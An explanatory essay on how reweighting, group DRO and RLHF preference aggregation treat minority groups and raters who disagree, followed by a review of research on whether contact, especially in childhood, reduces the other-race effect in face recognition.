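Byrd and Lipton took the idea from a proof by Soudry and colleagues about a simpler case, in which a straight boundary can separate two classes of points perfectly. Once it does, training can always reduce the loss further by making the model more confident. As confidence grows, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the points closest to the boundary. The boundary gradually moves as far as it can from the closest points on each side, so its final position depends on where those points are, not on how heavily the loss weights each one. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a theory of the fading effect in deep networks.

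Dropping examples differs from reweighting them because it changes which examples are in the training data. When Byrd and Lipton removed many photographs of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and reducing that class's weight did not restore the balance. Reweighting can still work if training stops early. A language model that they fine-tuned on pairs of sentences took more than 100 passes through the data to settle under the more extreme weights, and developers usually stop after three or four. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameter values, also preserves some of the effect of reweighting. But *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the amount preserved depends on settings unrelated to the weights, so a developer cannot determine the right weight from group sizes alone.

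### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

Reweighting can fail badly when a network can use a shortcut that works for most examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained reweighted networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men, so gender was a partial guide to hair colour. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the group it did worst on. The largest networks classified every training photograph correctly and had a lower average error, but they misclassified more than 60% of blond men, the group they did worst on.

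Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large network can apply the shortcut to the majority and memorise the few exceptions, which takes less memorising than ignoring the shortcut would. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, so if they carry a heavy weight, it has to learn features that work for both groups.

Dropping most of the majority examples worked much better than reweighting. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small one trained on all of it, on average and in its worst group. Dropping data helped the minority here because gender no longer predicted hair colour, whereas in the learning curve example with equal floors, dropping A's data hurt A without helping B. In simulations with groups of equal size, large models had a lower worst-group error than small ones, so balancing the dataset prevented a failure that reweighting had not.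 These results apply to gaps that come from a shortcut, and a gap in face matching may not come from one.

Text has so many possible shortcuts that balancing some can strengthen others. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) studied datasets where single words predicted the answer when they should not have. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Among the training examples containing the word "nobody", 2,368 had the label "contradiction" and only 13 had another label. Serrano and colleagues reweighted three datasets to even out thousands of such associations, then fine-tuned new models on them. These models relied on the words somewhat less, but strong evidence of the bias remained. One likely reason is that giving the 13 examples more weight does not make them more varied. Another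 is that the new weights strengthened the association between some two-word phrases and the answers, so a model could still recover the old pattern. The researchers conclude that developers may have to change the models as well as the data. They did not test collecting more varied sentences, which would address the first problem directly.

### Training for the worst group

Instead of choosing a fixed weight for each group, a developer can train the model to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

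$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. In the version from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 waterbird study, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. Each model update uses the current weights, so the emphasis shifts as different groups come to have high loss.

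Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting when a network fits every training example, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. In the 2019 study's version of the hair colour task, the worst-group error was 58.9% with both average loss and group DRO. When a strong penalty on large parameter values stopped the network from fitting every photograph, the worst-group error was 62.2% with average loss and 13.3% with group DRO. The average error was 4.2% with average loss and 6.5% with group DRO.

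Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with a simpler form of rebalancing, in which the training program draws examples from every group equally often. The table gives worst-group errors after they tuned each method's settings. The sentence task is again to judge how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" serve as a shortcut to "contradiction".

| Task | Average loss | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
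|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 36.3% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| Hair colour | 52.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 33.6% | 35.2% | 22.3% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks. On sentence pairs it made results slightly worse for the worst group, apparently because the model fitted the rare group very closely and the others less well. Group DRO improved worst-group results on all three tasks but raised the average error by 1.4 to 3.5 points. It can also move errors between groups. In the waterbird task, extra emphasis on small groups cut the worst-group error from 15.4% to 9.5%, but too much emphasis improved results for waterbirds on land and worsened them for landbirds on land.

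Later work suggests that developers may not need a special objective. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared leading methods with simple balancing of classes or groups, by dropping or reweighting examples. Balancing was as accurate as the leading methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels mattered more for choosing between models than for training them, which helps reconcile their results with Byrd and Lipton's. A developer who compares models by their worst-group accuracy on separate data can pick one whose training stopped while balancing still had an effect. Without group labels on that data, the developer could easily pick a later model with a better average but a worse result for the minority.

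## How feedback training combines raters who disagree

Rebalancing and training for the worst-performing group both assume that each example has a correct label. But when raters choose between a chatbot's answers, there may be no correct choice. Researchers disagree about what to do when one group supplies most of the ratings, or when groups prefer different answers.

### Two views of the rater pool

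On one view, models favour the people who supplied the ratings, so the remedy is a pool of raters that matches the population the model serves. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, argue that developers often use convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to recruit, which give some groups' judgements too much weight and others' too little. Even a carefully assembled pool can be unbalanced. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that 68.5% of the raters in PRISM, one of the most diverse public datasets of this kind, are white.

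Sana and colleagues propose a remedy modeled on citizens' assemblies. A lottery draws a panel of raters that matches the population on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. The developer can train on the panel's ratings alone, or use everyone's ratings and weight each rater by their chance of selection. To match US adults, the panel could include only 145 of 1,394 raters, which left 5,737 of 57,750 comparisons. The researchers concede that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

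On the other view, the method of combining ratings decides the outcome, and a broader pool of raters changes whose judgements are overridden. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that majority voting overrides minority groups however carefully a developer recruits them. They argue that no classifier can satisfy every user, so developers should choose openly whose judgement counts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that the losses accumulate, so a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them in none of these respects.

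### From choices to a reward, and from a reward to a model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the mathematics of the standard method. When a rater chooses between answers A and B, the developer assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of the rater picking A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

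$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. The formula suits raters who share one standard but apply it inconsistently. When a developer pools ratings from people with different standards, the formula treats their disagreement as noise.

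The developer then fits a reward model that makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, let $p$ be the share of all choices that went to A, and let $d$ be the reward gap $r(A) - r(B)$. The average loss is

$$L(d) = -p \ln \sigma(d) - (1 - p) \ln\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$. Solving for $d$ gives

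$$d = \ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The fitted reward gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled preference $p$. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the pool contains several groups, $p$ is the average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback.

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high rewards while staying near its starting point. If $\pi_0$ gives the original probability of each answer and $\pi$ the new one, training maximises

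$$\text{average reward under } \pi \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL term measures how far the probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets how hard training pursues reward. In the ideal case the solution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

so training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to one.

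### What changing the pool does

Suppose group 1 prefers answer A 90% of the time and group 2 prefers it 20% of the time. If group 1 supplies 80% of the choices, the pooled preference for A is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$, and the reward gap is $\ln(0.76/0.24) \approx 1.15$. With equal shares, the pooled preference is 55% and the reward gap is 0.20. In the table, the chatbot is assumed to be equally likely to give either answer before training.

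| Group 2's share of the pool | Pooled preference for A | Reward gap | Model answers A, β = 1 | Model answers A, β = 5 | Model that only maximises reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 1.15 | 76% | 99.7% | Always A |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | Always A |
| 60% | 48% | −0.08 | 48% | 40% | Always B |
| 80% | 34% | −0.66 | 34% | 3.5% | Always B |

Moving from an 80/20 pool to an equal one removes more than four-fifths of A's lead, but a model that only maximises reward still always answers A, against the wishes of 10% of group 1 and 80% of group 2. Once group 2's share of the pool, $s$, exceeds about 57%, $0.9(1 - s) + 0.2s$ falls below one half. The model then always answers B, against the wishes of 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 2.

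The example supports the claim that a broader pool changes who loses, but it also shows the benefit of a representative pool. If group 2 makes up 60% of users but only 20% of raters, the model answers A, which disappoints 52% of users, while B would disappoint 48%. Matching the pool to the users corrects that mistake about what most of them want, but it does not protect whichever group is in the minority.

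The effect of changing the pool also depends on how strongly training pursues reward. At $\beta = 1$, this model gives each answer as often as the pool prefers it, so every change in the pool changes its behaviour. At higher values, the model almost always gives the answer preferred by even a narrow majority. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers go further and take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the rewards. That would turn both 76% and 55% into 100%, so moving from an 80/20 pool to an equal one would change nothing.

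Real disagreements are often less stark than this one. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters and varied the ratio between them. With ten majority raters for each minority rater, the reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's. With equal numbers, it predicted 66.8% and 70.4%, respectively. Accuracy rose 28 points for the minority and fell five for the majority, which suggests that the groups did not want opposite things in every comparison. When groups care about different qualities, one reward model can learn both if each group supplies enough ratings.

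A broad pool of raters also has no effect on answers that the raters never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some raters would prefer a reply that draws on faith, and others a secular one. If the original chatbot produces only secular replies, the raters' comparisons cannot show that difference. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from existing models, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

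### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two answers, the fitted rewards combine raters' preferences through a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an answer to one of the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs of answers are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

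This follows from the slope condition for the single pair, which makes each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equal its actual win rate at the best fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them, but it doesn't directly account for how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information makes 80% of users one unit worse off each and the other 20% fifty units better off each. Mentioning the grant would then benefit users by 9.2 units on average, but four in five raters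 would vote against it, even if the pool of raters matched the users perfectly.

Better fitting cannot solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, no method can always identify from comparisons alone which answer has the higher average benefit. Richer questions can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under some assumptions, two comparisons from each rater reveal enough about the mix of preferences to pursue other goals. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that weighting by strength of feeling gives more influence to people with extreme preferences.

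Near-copies of an answer can also change which answer earns the highest reward. In the equal pool, 55% of raters prefer A to B. If the answers also include a clumsy rewording of B that everyone likes slightly less than the original, A beats each version of B 55% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.55. B beats A 45% of the time and its own copy 100% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.725. B now earns the highest reward, although most raters still prefer A. Chatbots often produce several versions of one answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but the developer has to decide which answers count as close.

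As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer, with a wide spread indicating disagreement. They tested it on data from raters who had been told to judge either helpfulness or harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model, which scored each answer near the bottom of its spread, did so 13.4% of the time, though it was slightly less accurate on helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%). However, the spread does not show who disagrees, and such cautious scoring could penalise an answer that most people want but a few strongly dislike.

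### Choosing the voting rule

The Borda count is one of many rules for combining rankings, and developers who use it have rarely chosen it deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose a rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

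| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules pick three different winners from the same votes. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so no ranking can respect all three majorities. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, which puts B first.

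Recruiting more raters may not remove such cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool grows, if preferences follow no particular pattern. One response is to let the model vary its answers. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote. For the 23 voters, that mixture gives A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. But if one answer beats all others, Nash learning without a KL term always gives that answer, so it would not help group 2 in the equal pool.

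Conitzer and colleagues propose having several raters rank the same answers, combining the rankings by a stated rule, and training the reward model on the result. This requires more ratings per prompt, and raters can still game some rules. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the rule takes the average, the third rater can lower the score from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Taking the median removes that incentive. Conitzer and colleagues also recommend choosing raters who represent the people affected, so recruitment still matters.

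### Protecting the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, applies the idea behind group DRO to preferences. It fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of whichever group is currently worst off:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \big(\text{average reward of group } g \text{ under } \pi\big) \;-\; \beta'\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

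Here a larger $\beta'$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The developer doesn't need to know which group each rater belongs to, because the program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

In a small test, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 compared trained chatbots with the original model. When majority raters outnumbered minority raters ten to one, the chatbot from ordinary training satisfied the minority's preferences better than the original did in 45.0% of comparisons. Equal numbers of each raised this to 52.6%, and MaxMin-RLHF raised it to 55.6%, with no loss to the majority. The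 test used only 50 prompts, so the difference between 52.6% and 55.6% could be chance.

The method is less convincing when groups want opposite things. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters' choices determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of group 1's rewards would fit its choices equally well. In the two-answer example, if each group's rewards average zero and the KL term is negligible, MaxMin-RLHF gives A and B equally often. After the addition, group 2 always has the lower reward, so the model always answers B. Because the raters' choices don't determine how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's, the developer has to decide. A very small group can also determine the outcome, because the method ignores group size.

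### Predicting particular raters

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by making the reward depend on the rater or the group. Giving A to group 1 and B to group 2 would disappoint 20% of group 2, compared with 80% when everyone gets A, while the share disappointed in group 1 would stay at 10%. Satisfying the rest would require knowing individual preferences, which some methods estimate from a handful of choices. However, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may narrow what users read and reinforce what they already think. Some decisions also have to be shared, as in Conitzer and colleagues' example of a government that wants one system for all its citizens.

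Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning for such shared decisions. Their model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The person deploying it specifies the makeup of a jury, for instance six men and six women. The program then repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters, predicts their votes and reports a typical verdict. When 18 online moderators designed juries to identify toxic comments, their juries changed 14% of the classifications.

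Jury learning lets a developer change the mix of raters without collecting new ratings, and it shows who dissents, but it still produces one verdict. A jury with equal numbers from groups 1 and 2 would favour A by 55% on average, as the equal pool did, so whoever allocates the seats decides which group is likely to be outvoted.

Knowing a rater's group also helps only if the groups' ratings differ consistently. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that uses different sub-networks for raters from different demographic groups. It outperformed every model it was compared with, including jury learning, on a large set of toxicity ratings, where age strongly predicted the ratings. On ratings of chatbot safety, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned language model did better.

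### Where a broader pool corrects errors

A broader pool of raters can correct mistakes about facts, such as whether a dialect phrase is a greeting or an insult. Suppose that 5% of raters speak the dialect and know that the phrase is a greeting, and that every rater chooses between a reply that treats it as friendly and one that treats it as an insult. If the other 95% guess at random, 52.5% of the pool prefers the friendly reply, and the model learns the right answer. But if the other 95% all take the phrase as an insult, only 5% prefer the friendly reply, its reward is 2.94 lower than the other reply's, and the model learns the mistake even if the pool is perfectly representative.

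Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explains why the two cases call for different pools of raters. When raters act as representatives who settle a question of values, they should mirror the population, because their authority depends on it. That is a reason to want a representative pool even if it leaves the model's answers unchanged. When raters supply evidence about facts, a developer needs people with the relevant knowledge, whether or not they mirror the population. For the greeting, the developer would send the question to speakers of the dialect or give their answers more weight.

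Developers can also lose such knowledge through quality checks. Coyne writes that when OpenAI's researchers recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such a check removes careless raters, but if the researchers do not know the dialect either, it can also remove the people who would have corrected them.

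## Does contact improve recognition of other races, and at what age?

On average, people who have had more contact with another race make slightly fewer mistakes recognising its faces. Researchers can test this contact hypothesis directly because each answer in a face recognition test is either right or wrong. In their 2001 review, Meissner and Brigham drew on 29 studies that had measured contact and found a correlation of −0.13 between contact and the other-race effect. Singh et al. (2021) repeated the analysis with 207 statistical tests from 65 papers and found a correlation of −0.15, with a stronger link for contact before the age of 18 than after it.

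The negative correlation means that people with more contact tend to have a smaller other-race effect. At −0.15, someone whose contact is one standard deviation above average would typically have an effect 0.15 standard deviations below average. Differences in contact would account for about 2% of the variation in the effect between people.

The true correlation could be even weaker, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Singh et al. found a correlation of −0.17 in published work but only −0.06 in unpublished work. Results from small studies are imprecise and should scatter evenly around the average, but Singh et al. found too few on the weak side. A standard correction estimates how many results are missing (26 here), adds them as mirror images of results on the strong side, and recalculates the average. This weakened the correlation to −0.05, which would account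 for 0.25% of the variation.

There are also reasons to think the true figure is higher. Many participants had met hardly anyone of the other race, and a quantity that barely varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. Most studies used questionnaires, where "contact" might mean a close friend or a colleague the participant never speaks to. Random errors of measurement weaken a correlation too:

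$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{contact}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{effect}}}$$

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measurement. If the contact questionnaires had a reliability of 0.8 and the other-race effect scores a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of −0.30 between them would appear as about −0.15.

### Location instead of questionnaires

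Stelter, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *Real-life outgroup exposure, self-reported outgroup contact and the other-race effect*, tried to avoid the weaknesses of questionnaires by estimating whom people were likely to meet from where they lived and went. Their six studies had 2,660 participants. In the most detailed one, 109 white residents of Hamburg let a phone app record their location for two weeks. Each participant's score was the average share of residents with a Turkish migration history in the city districts they spent time in, weighted by the time spent in each. Someone who divided their time equally between a district with a share of 20% and one with a share of 4% would score 12%. This score was not significantly related to how much better participants remembered white faces than Middle Eastern ones.

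The Hamburg result is weak evidence, however, because the face test was very unreliable. One way to check a test is to split it in half and see whether the same people do well on both halves. In Hamburg this gave a reliability of −0.29, so the scores held little consistent information about individuals, and even a perfect measure of contact would probably have predicted them poorly.

Two larger studies are harder to dismiss. One tested 1,079 white participants in the United States, and the other tested 1,079 in five German cities. Recognition had no significant relation to the ethnic makeup of the participants' neighbourhoods. The participants also answered questions about their contact with the other group. Stelter and colleagues calculated 30 correlations across the two studies. Four were significant, where chance alone would produce one or two, and the largest was −0.08. Still, a neighbourhood's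 makeup shows only whom residents might pass in the street at present.

Comparing whole groups gives the contact hypothesis more support. People in a minority usually see many more majority faces than people in the majority see minority faces, so they should have a smaller other-race effect. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect* that many studies of non-white participants find no effect at all. They also cite Lee and Penrod's 2022 meta-analysis of 234 studies, which found a larger effect in white participants than in others. When Lee and Penrod separated the other groups, however, the difference was significant only between white and Asian participants. The motivational account also predicts a smaller effect in minorities, because they have more reason to tell majority faces apart if most police officers and employers belong to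 the majority.

The choice of photographs can produce a similar result. In one of Stelter and colleagues' smaller studies, Black and white Americans both remembered white faces much better than Black ones, by similar margins. Since the other-race effect is an interaction between the observer's race and the face's race, the simplest explanation is that the Black faces in that set were harder to remember. Stelter and colleagues doubt this because Black participants also did better with white faces in a set of computer-generated portraits, but the margin there was much smaller.

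### Adoptees

Adoption across continents changes the faces a child sees almost completely, and at a known age. Sangrigoli, Pallier and colleagues (2005), in *Reversibility of the other-race effect in face recognition during childhood*, tested adults of Korean origin whom white families in France had adopted between the ages of three and nine. Participants saw a face for a quarter of a second or less, then picked it out from two. The adoptees recognised white faces better than Asian ones, as did a French comparison group. A Korean comparison group recognised Asian faces better.

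Five years later, de Heering, de Liedekerke and colleagues reported a different result in *The role of experience during childhood in shaping the other-race effect*. They tested 23 children aged six to 14 whom families in Belgium had adopted from China or Vietnam at two to 26 months old. The children studied ten faces at a time, for three seconds each. They then saw each face beside a new one and chose the one they remembered, so guessing would score 50%.

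| Group | White faces | Asian faces |
|---|---|---|
| 84 white children | 73% | 66% |
| 23 adopted children | 70% | 67% |

The white children had a clear other-race effect. The adopted children scored three points higher with white faces, but the difference was not significant, so de Heering and colleagues concluded that adoption had balanced their recognition of the two races but had not reversed the effect.

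The two studies conflict less than this suggests. The French adoptees' advantage with white faces was 2.3 points, smaller than the one in Belgium. It probably reached significance because the French task was so easy that every group scored above 92%, which left little room for scores to vary. Both sets of adoptees scored higher on white faces, but the samples, 12 people per group in France and 23 adoptees in Belgium, were too small to measure the advantage precisely.

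De Heering and colleagues suggest that length of exposure may also matter. The French adoptees had lived among white faces for 23 years on average, while the children in Belgium had done so for five to 14. Yet within the Belgian group, children who had been there longer were not better at recognising white faces relative to Asian ones. Those adopted before ten months also did not differ from those adopted later, although with so few children only a large difference would have been detectable. Age at adoption is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies. The French adoptees had spent at least three years among Korean faces and the Belgian ones at most 26 months among Asian faces, so if the earliest years were decisive, the Belgian children should have shown the stronger reversal.

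The reversal left the French adoptees with as large a gap as other French people, but it now fell on faces of the group they were born into. In Belgium the gap shrank, but the adopted children scored three points lower than the white children on white faces and only one point higher on Asian faces. Neither difference was significant by itself, so this is at most a hint that balancing the two abilities made them somewhat worse at one of them. The Belgian study had no comparison group of children in China or Vietnam, so we also cannot tell how much of their ability with Asian faces the adoptees had lost.

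Children adopted into a family of another race mostly see that race's faces in place of their own. The nearest equivalent for a model is training on group A and then on group B alone. Children at a mixed school see both groups, which is closer to training on a balanced dataset.

### Contact before and after the age of 12

McKone and colleagues' 2019 study is the most direct test of whether the age of contact matters. Researchers can rarely separate childhood contact from adult contact, because people who grow up among few members of another race usually meet few of them later. Immigration to Australia had weakened this link for many young people. In the samples that allowed the comparison, correlations between contact at primary school and contact in adulthood ranged from −0.04 to 0.44.

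They recruited 373 adults at Australian universities, with an average age of 21, in four samples:

- white people who had grown up in Western countries;
- Asian people who had grown up in Western countries;
- Asian people who had moved to Australia to study at 17 or older;
- white people of entirely British ancestry, who took tests with mostly northern European and more southern European faces, to see whether the same pattern held for a smaller physical difference.

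Each participant took two versions of the Cambridge Face Memory Test, one with faces from their own group and one with faces from the other. They also reported how much contact they had with members of each group as classmates, friends and neighbours at ages 5 to 12, at ages 12 to 18 and as adults. If contact matters, the other-race effect should be smaller in people who had more contact with the other group and larger in people who had more contact with their own.

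| Age at contact | Correlations in the predicted direction | Individually significant | p-value for the whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 12 | 20 of 20 | 13 | below 0.000001 |
| 12 to 18 | 13 of 16 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Adulthood | 19 of 29 | 1 | 0.119 |

The p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if contact at that age had no relation to recognition. Someone with many Asian classmates will often have Asian friends too, so the 20 correlations are not independent. To account for this, McKone and colleagues left the contact answers unchanged, shuffled the recognition scores among participants a million times, and counted how often the shuffled data gave a pattern as strong as the real one. For contact at secondary school, 13 of 16 correlations were in the correct direction. Treating them as independent would have given a p-value of 0.0085, which would look convincing,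 but shuffling gave 0.088.

Among the students who had moved from Asia, the size of the effect was unrelated to how long they had been in Australia, which ranged from a month to five years. Contact with friends also had no clear advantage over contact with classmates or neighbours at any age. This second result is evidence against Chiroro and Valentine's view that people must learn other-race faces as individuals, although children may well learn their neighbours' faces individually too.

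When the researchers plotted the size of the other-race effect against contact with other races in primary school, the fitted line reached zero at high levels. They concluded that enough contact before about age 12 can eliminate the effect, and that ordinary contact in adulthood does not reduce it.

### How far the age result can be trusted

The participants were recalling classmates from about ten years earlier and might have guessed. Someone who finds Asian faces easy to tell apart might have assumed that their school had many Asian children. McKone and colleagues reply that such guessing should have affected the reports for every age, yet only primary-school contact was significantly related to recognition. This is a good argument, but people may guess more about distant memories than recent ones, in which case the bias would be largest for primary school.

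The study was also correlational. An adult's difficulty with faces cannot have changed who was in their class at age eight, so the direction of cause is clearer than in most surveys. A third factor could still explain the link, because the changes in contact came partly from differences between city and country and from selective government schools, and children in those places may differ in other ways.

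The childhood result is based on only some of the 373 participants. The students who grew up in Asia had almost no white classmates, so the researchers could not include them in the analysis of childhood contact. Among the white participants in the other-race comparison, only the 57 tested in 2015 had enough Asian classmates at primary school for this analysis.

Contact could also have lasted seven years in primary school but only about three in adulthood for a typical participant, who was 21. Longer adult experience may have more effect. De Heering and colleagues cite an earlier study by de Heering and Rossion, in which teachers with almost ten years' experience were better at processing faces as wholes when the faces were children's rather than adults'. That result concerns age, not race, but it suggests that everyday experience can still change how adults see faces.

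McKone and colleagues tested whether the correlation at each age differed from zero, but not whether the correlations differed between ages. A p-value of 0.063 is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and they accept that contact in the teenage years might have a small effect.

Using difference scores matters most when asking whether contact removes a deficit, because the difference can shrink without any improvement on other-race faces. When the researchers used accuracy on other-group faces alone, eight of the ten correlations with primary-school contact were in the predicted direction, but only one was significant. They attribute this to differences in general memory, which add noise to the raw scores. That is plausible, but some of the narrowing may still have come from less practice with own-group faces.

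Subtracting one test score from another also adds noise. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.6, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only about 0.63. But this would have weakened the correlations at every age, so it cannot explain why the childhood ones were the strongest.

The age result can be checked against the wider literature, because Singh et al. sorted their 207 tests by when the contact took place.

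| Age at contact | Tests | Correlation with the other-race effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | 7 | −0.34 | −0.53 to −0.10 |
| 6 to 12 | 18 | −0.25 | −0.35 to −0.15 |
| 12 to 18 | 16 | −0.26 | −0.35 to −0.16 |
| Over 18 | 111 | −0.13 | −0.19 to −0.06 |
| Several periods combined | 55 | −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.06 |

Contact before 18 was linked to recognition of other races significantly more strongly than contact after 18, though adult contact also had a small but significant link. Contact before 12 and contact after 12 did not differ significantly, and the correlations for primary and secondary school were almost the same. These figures fit a sensitive period in childhood but do not support a cut-off at 12. Singh et al. found no significant link with contact in studies that used the Cambridge test, so McKone and colleagues' result is also unusual among studies using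 that test.

In two large studies, Stelter and colleagues asked 2,158 people about their contact with other races in childhood and adulthood. In Germany, people who reported more childhood contact had a very slightly smaller other-race effect (−0.07). In the United States, no measure of childhood contact was significantly related to the effect, but the amount of adult contact was (−0.08). These findings give the age result little support, though the studies are not a close replication. The researchers treated childhood as a single period, and the German participants, whose average age was 53, had to remember schooldays several decades earlier.

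### Attitudes and recognition

McKone and colleagues also measured prejudice, by asking participants how willing they would be to marry someone of another race, on a scale from 1 (would consider only their own race) to 9 (would consider only another race). Participants who reported more contact with the other race at secondary school or as adults were more willing. Contact in those periods was not significantly related to recognition, and willingness to marry did not predict the size of the other-race effect.

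The same questionnaire answers did predict attitudes, so poor questionnaires are a less likely explanation for the missing link between later contact and recognition. The results also suggest that people with more contact can have better attitudes towards a group without being better at recognising its members. The study does not show that contact caused the better attitudes, as people with less prejudice may have sought more contact. If contact did cause them, a programme that brought adults of different races together might reduce prejudice without making participants less likely to pick the wrong person from a police line-up.

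Attitudes and recognition may be more closely linked elsewhere. In large studies, Stelter and colleagues found a slightly larger other-race effect among people who preferred white people to the other group, though the correlation was only 0.07. They also found a correlation of 0.20 between group preference and recognition in Hamburg, but the face test there was the unreliable one. Such a link would fit the idea that motivation matters more where groups differ in status, since McKone and colleagues' participants came from groups of similar status.

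### Training adults

Adults can improve with deliberate practice. Singh et al. describe a 2009 experiment in which Lebrecht and colleagues trained white participants to tell individual Black or Asian faces apart. After five sessions, participants had a smaller other-race effect for the race they had practised, even with faces they had never seen. McKone and colleagues cite a study by Tanaka and colleagues in which adults improved somewhat after several thousand trials with feedback on each answer. McKone and colleagues compare this to learning a second language, which children pick up from the people around them but adults usually have to study.

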